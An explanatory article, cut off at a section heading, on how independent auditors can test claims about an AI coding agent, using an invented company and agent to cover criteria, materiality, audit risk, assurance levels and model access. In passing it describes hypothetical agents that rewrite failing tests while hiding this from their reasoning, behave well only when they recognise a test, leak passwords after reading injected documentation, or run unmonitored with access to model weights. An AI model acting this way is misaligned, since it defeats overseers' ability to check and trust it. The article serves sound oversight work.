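# Independent audits of AI systems: behaviour, internals and conduct in deployment

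## What an audit of an AI system is

In an audit of an AI system, an independent party tests a developer's claims about the system against stated criteria, gathers or checks the evidence for itself, and publishes a reasoned opinion. The practice is modelled on financial auditing, in which outside accountants examine a company's books and give shareholders an opinion on the accounts. Software engineering has a similar practice. A standard from the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, quoted in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), describes an audit as an independent check on whether software, and the way people develop it, follows the relevant regulations, plans and specifications.

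An audit of an AI system examines both a product and a company's conduct. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines auditing as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and reporting the results to the people concerned. The entity can be a system, an organisation, a process or any combination of them.

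The term "audit" does not have a settled meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for a wider examination that also covers how people built the system. The distinction comes from business accounting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for the wider examination and "level of assurance" for the degree of confidence that a reader can reasonably place in the audit's conclusions. The second usage is more convenient because the examination counts as an audit whether the auditor's opinion is strong or weak.

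### The parts of an audit

Larkfield, an invented company used here as an example, sells a coding agent called Tiller, which is a language model with software around it. Tiller reads a bug report, edits the customer's code, runs the tests and submits the change to a person for approval. Larkfield's engineers also use Tiller to work on the code that trains its successor.

Larkfield states that Tiller never alters a customer's live service unless a person has approved the change. This is a claim, a statement precise enough for someone to find it true or false, unlike "Tiller is safe". Larkfield is the audited company, and the auditor is an outside firm that gains nothing from either answer. The criteria are the standard the auditor uses to decide whether the claim holds. They may come from a law, an industry standard or a numerical threshold; here they come from Larkfield's written policy,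 which requires a named employee of the customer to approve each change separately. The evidence is any relevant information the auditor has produced or checked, such as its own test results, logs it pulled from Larkfield's servers rather than accepting copies from the company, and interviews with engineers. The opinion is the auditor's reasoned judgement of how far the evidence supports the claim. The users of the report are customers, insurers, regulators and members of the public who have to rely on Tiller or live with its effects and cannot inspect it themselves.

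An audit needs all of these parts. Without the written policy, two competent auditors could read the same log and disagree about whether to accept a blanket approval that the customer gave on Monday for the whole week. Without evidence of its own, the auditor merely repeats Larkfield's claims. And if no outsider sees the opinion, Larkfield has bought advice that it is free to ignore. Mökander and colleagues warn that managers may disregard an internal audit's recommendations when they threaten the business.

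### Evaluations, red teaming, certificates and safety reports

People often use "audit" for work that has only some of these parts, such as an evaluation, which is a test or measurement of a system. For example, an evaluator might give Tiller 500 bug reports and count the runs in which it touches the live service without approval. A count of zero would be useful evidence, but it would not settle the claim, because an agent that fails once in every 200 runs on average would still complete 500 runs without a failure about 8% of the time. An auditor, unlike an evaluator, also has to find out whether customers run the tested version and whether the 500 reports resemble real ones.

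In red teaming, people act as attackers and look for ways to make a system fail. If a red team gets Tiller to wipe a database, it has proved that the fault exists. Finding no faults proves much less, because the result depends on the team's skill and an open-ended search rarely shows what the team didn't try.

In certification, a body attests that a product meets a fixed standard, often on the basis of an audit. The certificate reports only a pass, so a buyer can act on it without following any reasoning. Some recent policy proposals, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* surveyed in September 2026, would have "independent verification organizations" certify models against specific claims or requirements. But AI systems keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion can be accurate when the auditor reaches it and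 misleading within days or weeks. Unlike a certifier who reports only a pass, an auditor can limit an opinion to one version of Tiller and state what would overturn it.

A company's own safety report may contain claims, evidence and careful argument, but it lacks the independent party that an audit requires. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the developer's own conclusion that its deployed models pose a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own, against human intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and only the METR review comes close to an audit.

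An outside reviewer can reach a different conclusion from the company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), whose reviewers saw non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding is about Anthropic's argument, and the risk may still have been low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in line with an updated review.

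### What there is to examine

The model inside Tiller is a large file of numbers called weights. When text goes in, a program converts it into numbers, combines them with the weights through successive layers of arithmetic, and produces a prediction of the next piece of text. The intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, but the activations differ for every request and are lost afterwards unless somebody records them.

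A model's weights come from a training run, not from an engineer writing them by hand. During the run, software repeatedly feeds the model training data, compares its output with the output the developer wants, and adjusts the weights to make the wanted output more likely. Training usually starts with a long stage on a huge body of text, followed by shorter stages that reward good answers or working code. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which an examiner can use to find out at what stage a behaviour appeared.

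Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Tiller, for example, may generate several pages on why a test fails before making a one-line fix. The chain of thought is the most readable evidence an auditor has of how a model reached an answer. But it is itself output, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that produced the answer.

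A language model alone only produces text. The system prompt is the standing instruction that Larkfield places before every customer's request. The harness is the ordinary software that lets the model act. It supplies files, executes the commands in the model's output, returns the results and blocks any action the permissions forbid. If the output contains a command to delete a folder, the harness deletes the folder. The same weights in two different harnesses therefore make two systems, and one may be harmful even if the other is harmless.

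Public release is when Larkfield opens Tiller to customers. Internal deployment is Larkfield's own use of a model, often before a release or without one. A developer may keep even its most capable model for internal use, as Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, the cut-off date of its August risk report.

How much of this an auditor sees depends on access. Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect and experiment on the model's weights and activations. Much of the evidence lies outside the model. The sources that Brundage and colleagues list include output probabilities and checkpoint histories, but also records of computing use, board minutes and casual conversations with employees.

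### The three objects of a full audit

A full audit covers what the system does with given inputs, what happens inside the model and how the developer trained it, and how the system behaves in use, including inside the company that built it. It covers all three because each can have a fault that auditors would very probably miss if they examined only the other two.

**Input-output behaviour.** An auditor can send a system inputs and check its outputs, which can reveal faults that other evidence misses. Suppose Tiller would copy a user's passwords into a public file if the documentation of a free software package told coding agents to do so. No attacker has tried this yet, so the deployment logs don't show the fault. Nobody trained it in on purpose, so the training records look ordinary, and no known method can identify from the weights every input that will make a model fail. The auditor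 can still find the fault by giving Tiller documentation that contains the instruction. Raji and colleagues describe a well-known audit of this kind, which found large gaps in commercial face-analysis systems' error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. A person whose photograph is misread sees only one mistake, so finding the pattern requires a tester to run many labelled faces through the system and compare the error rates.

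**Internals and training.** In one training run, Larkfield's grading software mistakenly scores Tiller's chain of thought as well as its code, so the run rewards reasoning that the grader rates highly. If Tiller tended to make failing tests pass by rewriting them, it may learn to leave that plan out of its reasoning but still carry it out. Behavioural tests that rely on the reasoning would then show fewer problems, as would the deployment logs, because the deployment monitor reads the same text. The training records show what happened, and comparing checkpoints from before and after the run can show what it changed. The example is plausible. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, has a section on the exposure of chain-of-thought reasoning to grading pressure.

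**Conduct in deployment.** A team at Larkfield, late with a project, runs Tiller overnight with the monitor off and with credentials that give access to the company's stored model weights. The model is identical to the one the auditor tested, and it passed every test in the standard harness. The fault is in how the team deployed it, and only someone who examines account permissions, logs and what engineers do when they are in a hurry will find it. Here too, thezvi has a section on a real case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

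Behaviour, internals and conduct in deployment overlap. The chain of thought is an output and also a clue to the internals, and the harness affects all three. Separating them helps prevent what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole.

### Where the division came from

Mökander and colleagues date the field of AI auditing to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*. The systems of that period ranked search results, set prices or chose what appeared in a news feed, and the auditors were mostly outsiders. Mittelstadt (2016), in *Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems*, sorted their work into three kinds. A functionality audit explains why a system makes its decisions, well enough to predict what it will do with new inputs. A code audit examines the program's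 code. An impact audit measures the types, severity and prevalence of the system's effects. He recognised that no single kind was enough. A code audit can miss discrimination that emerges only when the program processes particular data. Shoppers who compare time-stamped prices can show that a retailer charges them different amounts, but not why.

Raji and colleagues argued that external auditors could see only a model's outputs, not its training data or intermediate models, and usually arrived after the system had done harm. They proposed that a team of employees follow a system from first idea to launch and produce documents at each stage that together formed the audit report. The team's findings could give the company grounds to abandon the product. Financial auditors had faced a similar problem of access in the 1950s, when they audited "around the computer" with manual procedures. After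 the Equity Funding scandal and new legislation in the 1970s, they came under pressure to examine the systems directly. Internal auditors lack independence because they work for the company they examine, and Raji and colleagues offered internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny.

General-purpose language models did not fit the older scheme. Mökander and colleagues understood a functionality audit as starting from a system's purpose, but a model that can draft contracts, tutor children and write code has no single purpose. An impact audit needs effects to observe, and a model has few before release. No one can read a model's weights like source code, so in their account the code audit became a model audit, which covers design, training data and test performance. They proposed three layers: governance audits of the company that builds the model, model audits after the first stage of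 training and before release, and application audits of the products that others build on it. Findings at each layer would inform the others, and some checking would continue after release.

This scheme follows the supply chain from developer to product, which suited a time when the main worry was what other firms would do with a released model. It does not obviously cover a developer that runs an unreleased agent on its own systems. The division into behaviour, internals and conduct is based on where the evidence of a fault is found, and it treats internal deployment and public use alike.

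### Who does this work in December 2026

The outside examiners of the most capable models include non-profit groups such as METR and Transluce and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only black-box access and produced one-off snapshots, and few looked at how the companies were run. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further by piloting an assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, though it covered one kind of risk over one month. In September there was still no standard for a rigorous audit, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and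 SpaceX have now agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

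## Setting the claims, the criteria and the level of assurance

Before testing anything, an auditor must agree with the company on what to test, which standard to apply and how much confidence its opinion should give the reader. Financial auditors settle these points in a planning stage. Many of their methods work for an AI system with small changes, but several depend on features of company accounts that AI systems lack.

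### Three claims about Tiller

Larkfield sells Tiller through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which customers' software sends tasks to Larkfield's servers and receives the results. For a full audit the company puts forward one claim about behaviour, one about internals and training, and one about conduct in deployment:

- (a) Tiller alters or deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.
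- (b) Training has left Tiller with no objective in conflict with its stated one, which is to complete the user's task within the user's permissions.
- (c) Larkfield recorded and reviewed every unpermitted action that Tiller took in six months of internal use.

An auditor could not test these claims as worded. If Tiller executes 40 commands for each bug report, Larkfield can make the rate in claim (a) look 40 times lower by counting commands as tasks. The auditor and Larkfield therefore agree that a task is one bug report, from its arrival until Tiller submits a change or gives up. For claim (a), an action is permitted if the customer's settings and instructions allow it. The claim covers customers' tasks on one named version of Tiller in the standard harness. Claim (c) covers 1 April to 30 September 2026, and an unpermitted action is anything outside Larkfield's written policy for internal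 use, harmful or not. Claim (b) is harder to make testable, because researchers have no agreed way to establish what objectives a model has.

Financial auditors start from a more orderly set of claims. When managers present accounts, they make assertions, some only by implication. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States, sorts these assertions into five groups in *AS 1105*. Managers assert that the assets exist and the transactions happened, that the accounts are complete, that the amounts are right, that the company holds the rights and owes the debts it reports, and that it has classified and described everything properly.

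The grouping is useful because each kind of error needs its own test. An auditor tests whether recorded stock exists by looking for it in the warehouse, and tests whether the record is complete by picking items in the warehouse and looking for them in the record. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling, gives the example of a company that may have left sales out of its books. The auditor should sample shipping documents in that case, because a sample of recorded sales cannot contain an unrecorded one.

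Claim (c) is an assertion of completeness, so the same reasoning applies. An auditor who samples Larkfield's incident register will see only the incidents that somebody registered. To find the others, the auditor needs a record that exists whether or not anyone noticed a problem, such as the servers' log of executed commands. Claim (a) resembles an assertion that an amount is right. Claim (b) fits none of the five groups, an early sign that it will cause problems.

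### Criteria, and their absence for alignment

Accountants examine subjects other than accounts, such as a company's report on its environmental performance. The international standard for that work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It is a better guide for AI auditors than the rules for financial statements, because its users already examine subjects that have no ledger.

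The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the same standard, describes suitable criteria as relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. Vague expectations don't qualify. Even clear criteria can measure different things. One company might judge customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months, and these measures could lead to opposite conclusions about the same shop.

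Claims (a) and (c) have usable criteria in the customer's permission settings and in Larkfield's policy. For claim (b), the auditor would need a standard for alignment, the match between the objectives a system pursues in practice and the ones its developer intended. There is no accepted standard for this comparable to the accounting rules for when to record a sale. Claim (b) therefore fails on reliability, because two auditors with the same weights and training records could disagree about whether an "objective" is a pattern in Tiller's behaviour or something they must find in its activations, and about how strong either would have to be to count.

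The auditor cannot solve this by promising less confidence. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' guidance, criteria that are unsuitable for a high level of assurance are unsuitable for a low one too. But an auditor may take on those aspects of a subject that do have suitable criteria, if necessary with a statement that the report does not cover the whole. For Tiller, it could replace claim (b) with two narrower claims:

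- No stage of training rewarded Tiller for an action that its permissions forbade.
- A specified set of methods found no conflicting objective in Tiller, after the same methods had found deliberately planted objectives in at least nine of ten test models.

An auditor could find either of these true or false. Even together, they would not establish claim (b), because Tiller might have a conflicting objective that no reward directly encouraged and that differs from all the planted ones. The auditor and Larkfield would also have written these criteria specifically for this audit. The guidance allows that unless the result misleads the report's users, and it recommends that the users or whoever commissioned the audit acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. If Larkfield then advertised Tiller as "audited for hidden objectives", most buyers would take this to mean the original claim.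 Criteria set by law usually avoid this problem, because auditors presume they are suitable unless something indicates otherwise.

### Materiality without money

No set of accounts is free of errors, so a financial auditor decides in advance how large an error has to be before it matters. This threshold is called materiality. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its definition from the US Supreme Court: a fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Under the international standard, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended users.

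In a financial audit the threshold is mostly an amount of money, which makes errors easy to combine. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who checks every twentieth item in a 1,000-item account and finds overstatements totaling $3,000. Multiplying by 20 gives a projected overstatement of $60,000 for the whole account. The auditor compares this figure with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the account could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. The auditor can also add the $60,000 to the errors found in other accounts.

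Harm from an AI system has no common unit of this kind. Suppose that in 100,000 tasks Tiller deletes six temporary files without permission, overwrites one customer's settings and wipes the only copy of another customer's order database. These eight failures come to 0.8 in 10,000, so claim (a) holds, but the customer who lost the database would still consider the loss material. An auditor could put a price on the lost orders, but it would struggle to price a leaked medical record or a security weakness that no attacker has used yet. The number of tasks matters too, because at 3 million tasks a month, a rate just under the threshold still allows almost 300 unpermitted changes every month.

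The international standard leaves room for judgement about materiality. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition lists qualitative factors that may bear on it, including the number of people affected, the seriousness of breaking a rule and whether somebody acted intentionally. It gives the example of a hospital emergency department that meets three criteria for value for money and narrowly misses a fourth, and leaves the auditor to decide that case without a formula.

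An AI auditor can make such judgements more disciplined by setting a separate threshold for each class of harm before it sees any results. For Tiller, it might accept Larkfield's 1 in 10,000 for changes the customer can reverse, but treat a single confirmed case of permanent loss as material. It would report the classes separately so that a good result in one could not offset a bad result in another. Another auditor might choose different thresholds, and readers can allow for that only if the report states the ones used.

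The cause of a failure can matter more than its size. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor who discovers fraud must ordinarily consider wider implications than one who discovers an error. Tiller might delete a test file because it misread a folder name, or because the deletion made a failing test disappear. Either deletion counts once towards claim (a), but the second is also evidence about claim (b) and should change what the auditor examines next.

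### Tests of controls and substantive tests

An auditor can gather evidence about a claim in two ways. In a substantive test, it examines the subject directly, for example by checking a sample of payments against invoices. In a test of controls, it examines a procedure or mechanism meant to prevent or catch faults, such as the rule that a second employee must approve each payment.

The main control behind claim (a) is the filter in Tiller's harness that blocks forbidden commands. To test it, the auditor can send forbidden commands straight to the harness, find out who can change the settings, and check the records for periods when someone switched the filter off. For a substantive test, the auditor would run Tiller on many tasks and compare every file before and after.

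The two kinds of test measure different things, because a control can lapse without causing any harm. A payment without a signature may still be proper, so financial auditors can tolerate fairly high lapse rates. The PCAOB describes an auditor who can accept lapses in up to 5% of cases, checks 60 items, finds none, and may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. A sample of 60 tasks would be almost useless for testing a claim about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. However, a command filter is ordinary software that applies the same rule every time, so an auditor can learn more from reading its code than from checking a small sample of past cases. That advantage disappears when the control is itself an AI model, such as a monitor that reads Tiller's output and flags suspicious actions, because its errors are as hard to predict as Tiller's.

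The international standard requires an auditor offering the higher of the two levels of assurance to test whether controls work in practice if it intends to rely on them, or if other procedures alone cannot supply enough evidence. The second condition applies to rare and severe failures. The auditor may never see Tiller wipe a database in testing, however many tasks it runs, so much of its confidence has to come from the filter and the backups. Interviews with Larkfield's engineers would not be enough. Under the PCAOB's standard on evidence, asking a company's staff cannot by itself support a conclusion that a control works.

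For claim (c), the audit is about the control itself, because Larkfield catches faults by recording and reviewing incidents. The auditor can test the control directly by having someone carry out known unpermitted actions on Larkfield's systems, with the consent of a few senior managers, and checking whether the actions appear in the register. The engineers who keep the register should not know the dates of these tests. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants warns in its guidance that an auditor who discusses its detailed procedures with the company may make them too predictable to work.

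### The audit risk model

Financial auditors use a simple equation to decide how much substantive testing they need, given what they know about the controls. *Materiality and Audit Risk*, a teaching page on Bradley University's website, has it in its usual form:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the terms. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk is how susceptible an item is to such an error before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls will fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss the error. Inherent and control risk depend on the company, so the auditor can only assess them, but it can lower detection risk by testing more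 or testing better.

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5% and sets inherent risk at 1, the maximum. If it finds that the controls would stop about half of all material errors, control risk is 0.5 and the allowable detection risk is 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 0.10, or 10%. If it cannot rely on the controls at all, control risk is 1 and the allowable detection risk falls to 0.05 ÷ (1 × 1) = 0.05, or 5%. For claim (a), the auditor would then need about 30,000 test tasks without a failure instead of about 23,000.

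Other evidence can further reduce the amount of detailed testing needed. The PCAOB splits detection risk into the risk that the detailed tests miss an error and the risk that the auditor's other substantive procedures miss it. These other procedures include analytical procedures, which compare figures with the auditor's expectations. An auditor of Tiller could look for unexplained rises in the number of customers who restore files from backup. If such checks would miss 30% of material errors and control risk is 0.5, the detailed tests can be allowed to miss up to 33%.

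The PCAOB presents the equation as a planning aid that leaves out some relevant factors. For AI systems, each of the three quantities on its right-hand side raises a problem.

An auditor cannot infer a new model's inherent risk directly from past cases. An accountant who has seen many companies' accounts in an industry has some idea which items tend to go wrong, but Tiller comes from a new training run, and its predecessor's good record may not carry over. The cautious choice is to set inherent risk at 1, which requires more testing. An audit risk of 5% then means that if Tiller has a material fault, there is a 5% chance that the controls and the auditor will both miss it. This is not the share of passing systems that have such a fault, which nobody can work out without knowing how common the faults are.

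Detection risk is often higher than the number of tests suggests. The PCAOB's worked figures assume that errors unrelated to sampling, such as choosing the wrong procedure, are negligible. An AI auditor cannot assume this, because some models show evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested and to behave differently when they are. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a faulty version of Tiller would recognise the auditor's tests and behave well in all of them. If the tests would otherwise miss the fault 5% of the time, the true detection risk is 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.24. If the auditor also cannot rely on the controls, audit risk is 24% instead of the planned 5%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not bring it below 20%. Financial auditors face a milder form of this problem. The PCAOB notes that people may carry out a procedure differently while an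 auditor watches, and that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

Control risk and detection risk may also have a common cause. Multiplying them is correct only if detection risk is the chance of missing faults that the controls have already missed. Suppose Larkfield's monitor misses half of all faults and the auditor's tests miss a tenth. If they miss faults independently, both will miss 5% of them. But if both rely on Tiller's chain of thought, both will miss any fault that leaves no trace there. In the worst case, the monitor also misses every fault the auditor misses, so together they miss 10%, twice the target. An auditor should therefore prefer tests that use different evidence from the company's own controls, even if those tests are weaker on their own.

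### Levels of assurance

An auditor must also decide how much confidence it will offer. The IAASB distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states whether the subject meets the criteria. For limited assurance, it accepts a higher risk, does less work, and states only whether anything came to its attention that suggests a material error. For example, it might rely more on interviews, check fewer items, or use quarterly figures instead of monthly ones. The threshold for materiality is the same at both levels because it depends on what the report's users need to know.

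According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' guidance, the level of assurance an auditor plans to obtain cannot ordinarily be quantified, and limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance. Accountants make up for this by summarising the work they did and relying on a shared professional understanding of what each level involves, which AI auditors don't have yet.

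Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Each level specifies how long the auditor works, what it can see and what it has to take on trust. At the middle levels, the auditor examines safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Grey-box access gives a partial view of a system's workings, more than black-box access but less than white-box access.

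| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, some internal documents, key staff | No glaring problem in one system under standard tests | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, full safety cases, incident records, staff in several departments | The company ran its own evaluations as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
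| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Compliance even by a company that is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

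They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might, for example, be companies that in the past year had produced a system less than three months behind the best. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible and thought both could be ready in 2027 only if large investments began soon.

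These levels do not correspond exactly to the accountants' two. AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such an engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A larger difference is that an auditor at AAL-2 still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it, whereas the PCAOB's rules require an ordinary financial audit to give reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement from error or fraud. AAL-2, the level recommended for the most advanced AI developers, is thus less demanding in this respect than the yearly audit of a listed company's accounts.

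The three claims about Tiller need different levels. An AAL-1 auditor could run the tests for claim (a) through the API, but confirming that customers receive the same version of Tiller is part of AAL-2. Claim (c) contains the word "every", which samples can't establish if Larkfield might have hidden something, so full confidence in it would take AAL-3. A single overall level would either understate the result for claim (a) or overstate the result for claim (c), but the international standard permits a separate conclusion, at its own level of assurance, for each aspect of a subject. The auditor can work at AAL-2, give a fairly firm opinion on claim (a), and state that its opinion on claim (c) assumes Larkfield concealed no logs.

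### Whether auditing is premature

Some researchers doubt that the field is ready for this. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems had acted against their developers' intentions. More people were then proposing that outside groups check developers' safety cases and their promises to slow development. Cotra (2026) considers these roles valuable but thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

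Cotra's argument concerns the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. She argues that the science is unsettled, because no established method measures whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark. She also argues that companies' claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. She concludes that the field needs much more evidence before it can agree on standards, and that outside groups should help produce it by forming hypotheses about the risk, inventing ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

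She expects several benefits from publication. Companies could copy and test each other's safety methods, which, for legal and competitive reasons, they rarely share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from fast progress, could take part in setting standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She cites METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR published an account of its methods in that investigation but withheld its prompts and code.

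Cotra's proposal also suggests a reply to her objection. An assessor can publish its evidence and judgement without certifying anything. Accountants already do something similar in an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which they carry out specified checks and report what they found without drawing a conclusion. But the client agrees to those checks in advance, whereas Cotra wants investigators to devise new tests in response to what they find. For the broad version of claim (b), her kind of investigation is the honest option. The auditor can publish what it found in Tiller's training records and activations, explain how it interprets the findings, and give no opinion on whether Tiller has a conflicting objective.

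The objection is much weaker against the other claims. An auditor can check whether Tiller changed a file without permission, or whether Larkfield logged an incident, without a theory of alignment, and waiting for one would leave both unchecked. Cotra also hopes that readers can form their own views from the published evidence, but Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. An outside scientist may want the data, while an insurer deciding whether to cover Tiller's customers mostly wants a conclusion it can act on. Brundage and colleagues accept, though, that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against, and Cotra is right that none exist yet for loss of control.

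### Harms outside the scope

An audit can test every claim rigorously and still miss an AI system's worst effects. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed scheme for outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

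Methods borrowed from accounting can make this worse. A company that publishes accounts cannot report its cash and leave out its debts, but Larkfield chose its own three claims. Materiality depends on the common needs of the report's intended users. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' guidance allows the auditor to limit those users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common when a report may have many readers with different interests. For Tiller, those stakeholders would probably be its business customers.

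Suppose a hospital uses Tiller to update its booking system, and Tiller writes code with a security flaw that attackers later use to steal patients' records. Tiller changed only files it had permission to change, it pursued no conflicting objective, and the work took place outside Larkfield. All three claims can be true even though the patients, who have never heard of Tiller, suffered the most serious harm in this example.

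An auditor can look for such gaps before it accepts the work. The same guidance suggests that when a company asks for a report on one part of its activities, the auditor should consider whether more significant parts with less favourable outcomes are being left out. It also says an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to choose the criteria. An auditor could check the proposed claims against the four categories of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, failures of information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Larkfield's claims all concern unintended behaviour and cover only part of it.

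Each added claim costs money and needs suitable criteria, so no single audit will cover everything. Larkfield's auditor keeps the three claims but insists on stating on the first page of its report that it did not examine the security of the code Tiller writes, criminals' use of Tiller, or the protection of Tiller's weights against theft.

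## Obtaining access to the model, the company and its records

Larkfield and its auditor have agreed on what the audit will test. The auditor now needs access to the evidence, nearly all of which is on Larkfield's servers or in its employees' memories. A company that controls access can narrow an audit by restricting it, even if the company disputes none of the findings.

The field has no agreed scale of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, uses three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. A finer scale is more useful for planning an audit, because the auditor needs to know which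 further claims it could test with each extra piece of access.

### Access to the model

Any customer can buy access to the public API. With it, the auditor can send Tiller bug reports and compare every file before and after. This is the main test for claim (a), that Tiller alters or deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. But the auditor sees only finished output and refusals. It can't tell whether its account gets the same version of Tiller as other customers, and Larkfield would easily recognise an account that sends 30,000 bug reports in a week.

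A released system is usually a model plus filters that block some of its output, and the public API shows only the combined result. An API without the filters lets the auditor measure the model separately. If Tiller's model issues a forbidden command in 1 of every 200 tasks, claim (a) is true only while the command filter stops more than 98% of those commands. If the model almost never issues one, the claim hardly depends on the filter. METR (2026) had this kind of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided API access to both the final model and a "railfree" version.

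OpenAI also gave METR the raw chain of thought, whereas ordinary users may get only a summary. The raw text lets auditors begin to test claims about why a system acted, for example whether Tiller deleted a test file by mistake or to make the test suite pass. If auditors can also edit the reasoning and let the model continue from the edited text, they can find out whether a line of thought changes what the model does.

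Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the auditor chooses. It helps show whether earlier training removed a behaviour or only suppressed it, since a suppressed behaviour may return after a little retraining. The audit of Tiller also needs fine-tuning to make ten test models with planted objectives, because one of the two narrow claims that replaced claim (b) relies on methods that can find those objectives. If Larkfield makes the test models, its engineers will know what the auditor is supposed to find.

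To apply those methods, the auditor needs access to the activations and weights. It can run Tiller on a task, record the activations and search them for patterns associated with a hidden objective, or change the patterns and see how the output changes. A server at Larkfield can run these experiments and send back the results, so the auditor does not need its own copy of the weights.

The other narrow claim is that no stage of training rewarded Tiller for an action that its permissions forbade. An auditor cannot reconstruct the history of a training run from the finished weights, so they need the training tasks, the grading software, the scores and the checkpoints. A single rewarded violation in a sample of scored runs would disprove the claim. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that the claim is true, especially if Larkfield chose the sample or left out a stage.

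### Access to the company

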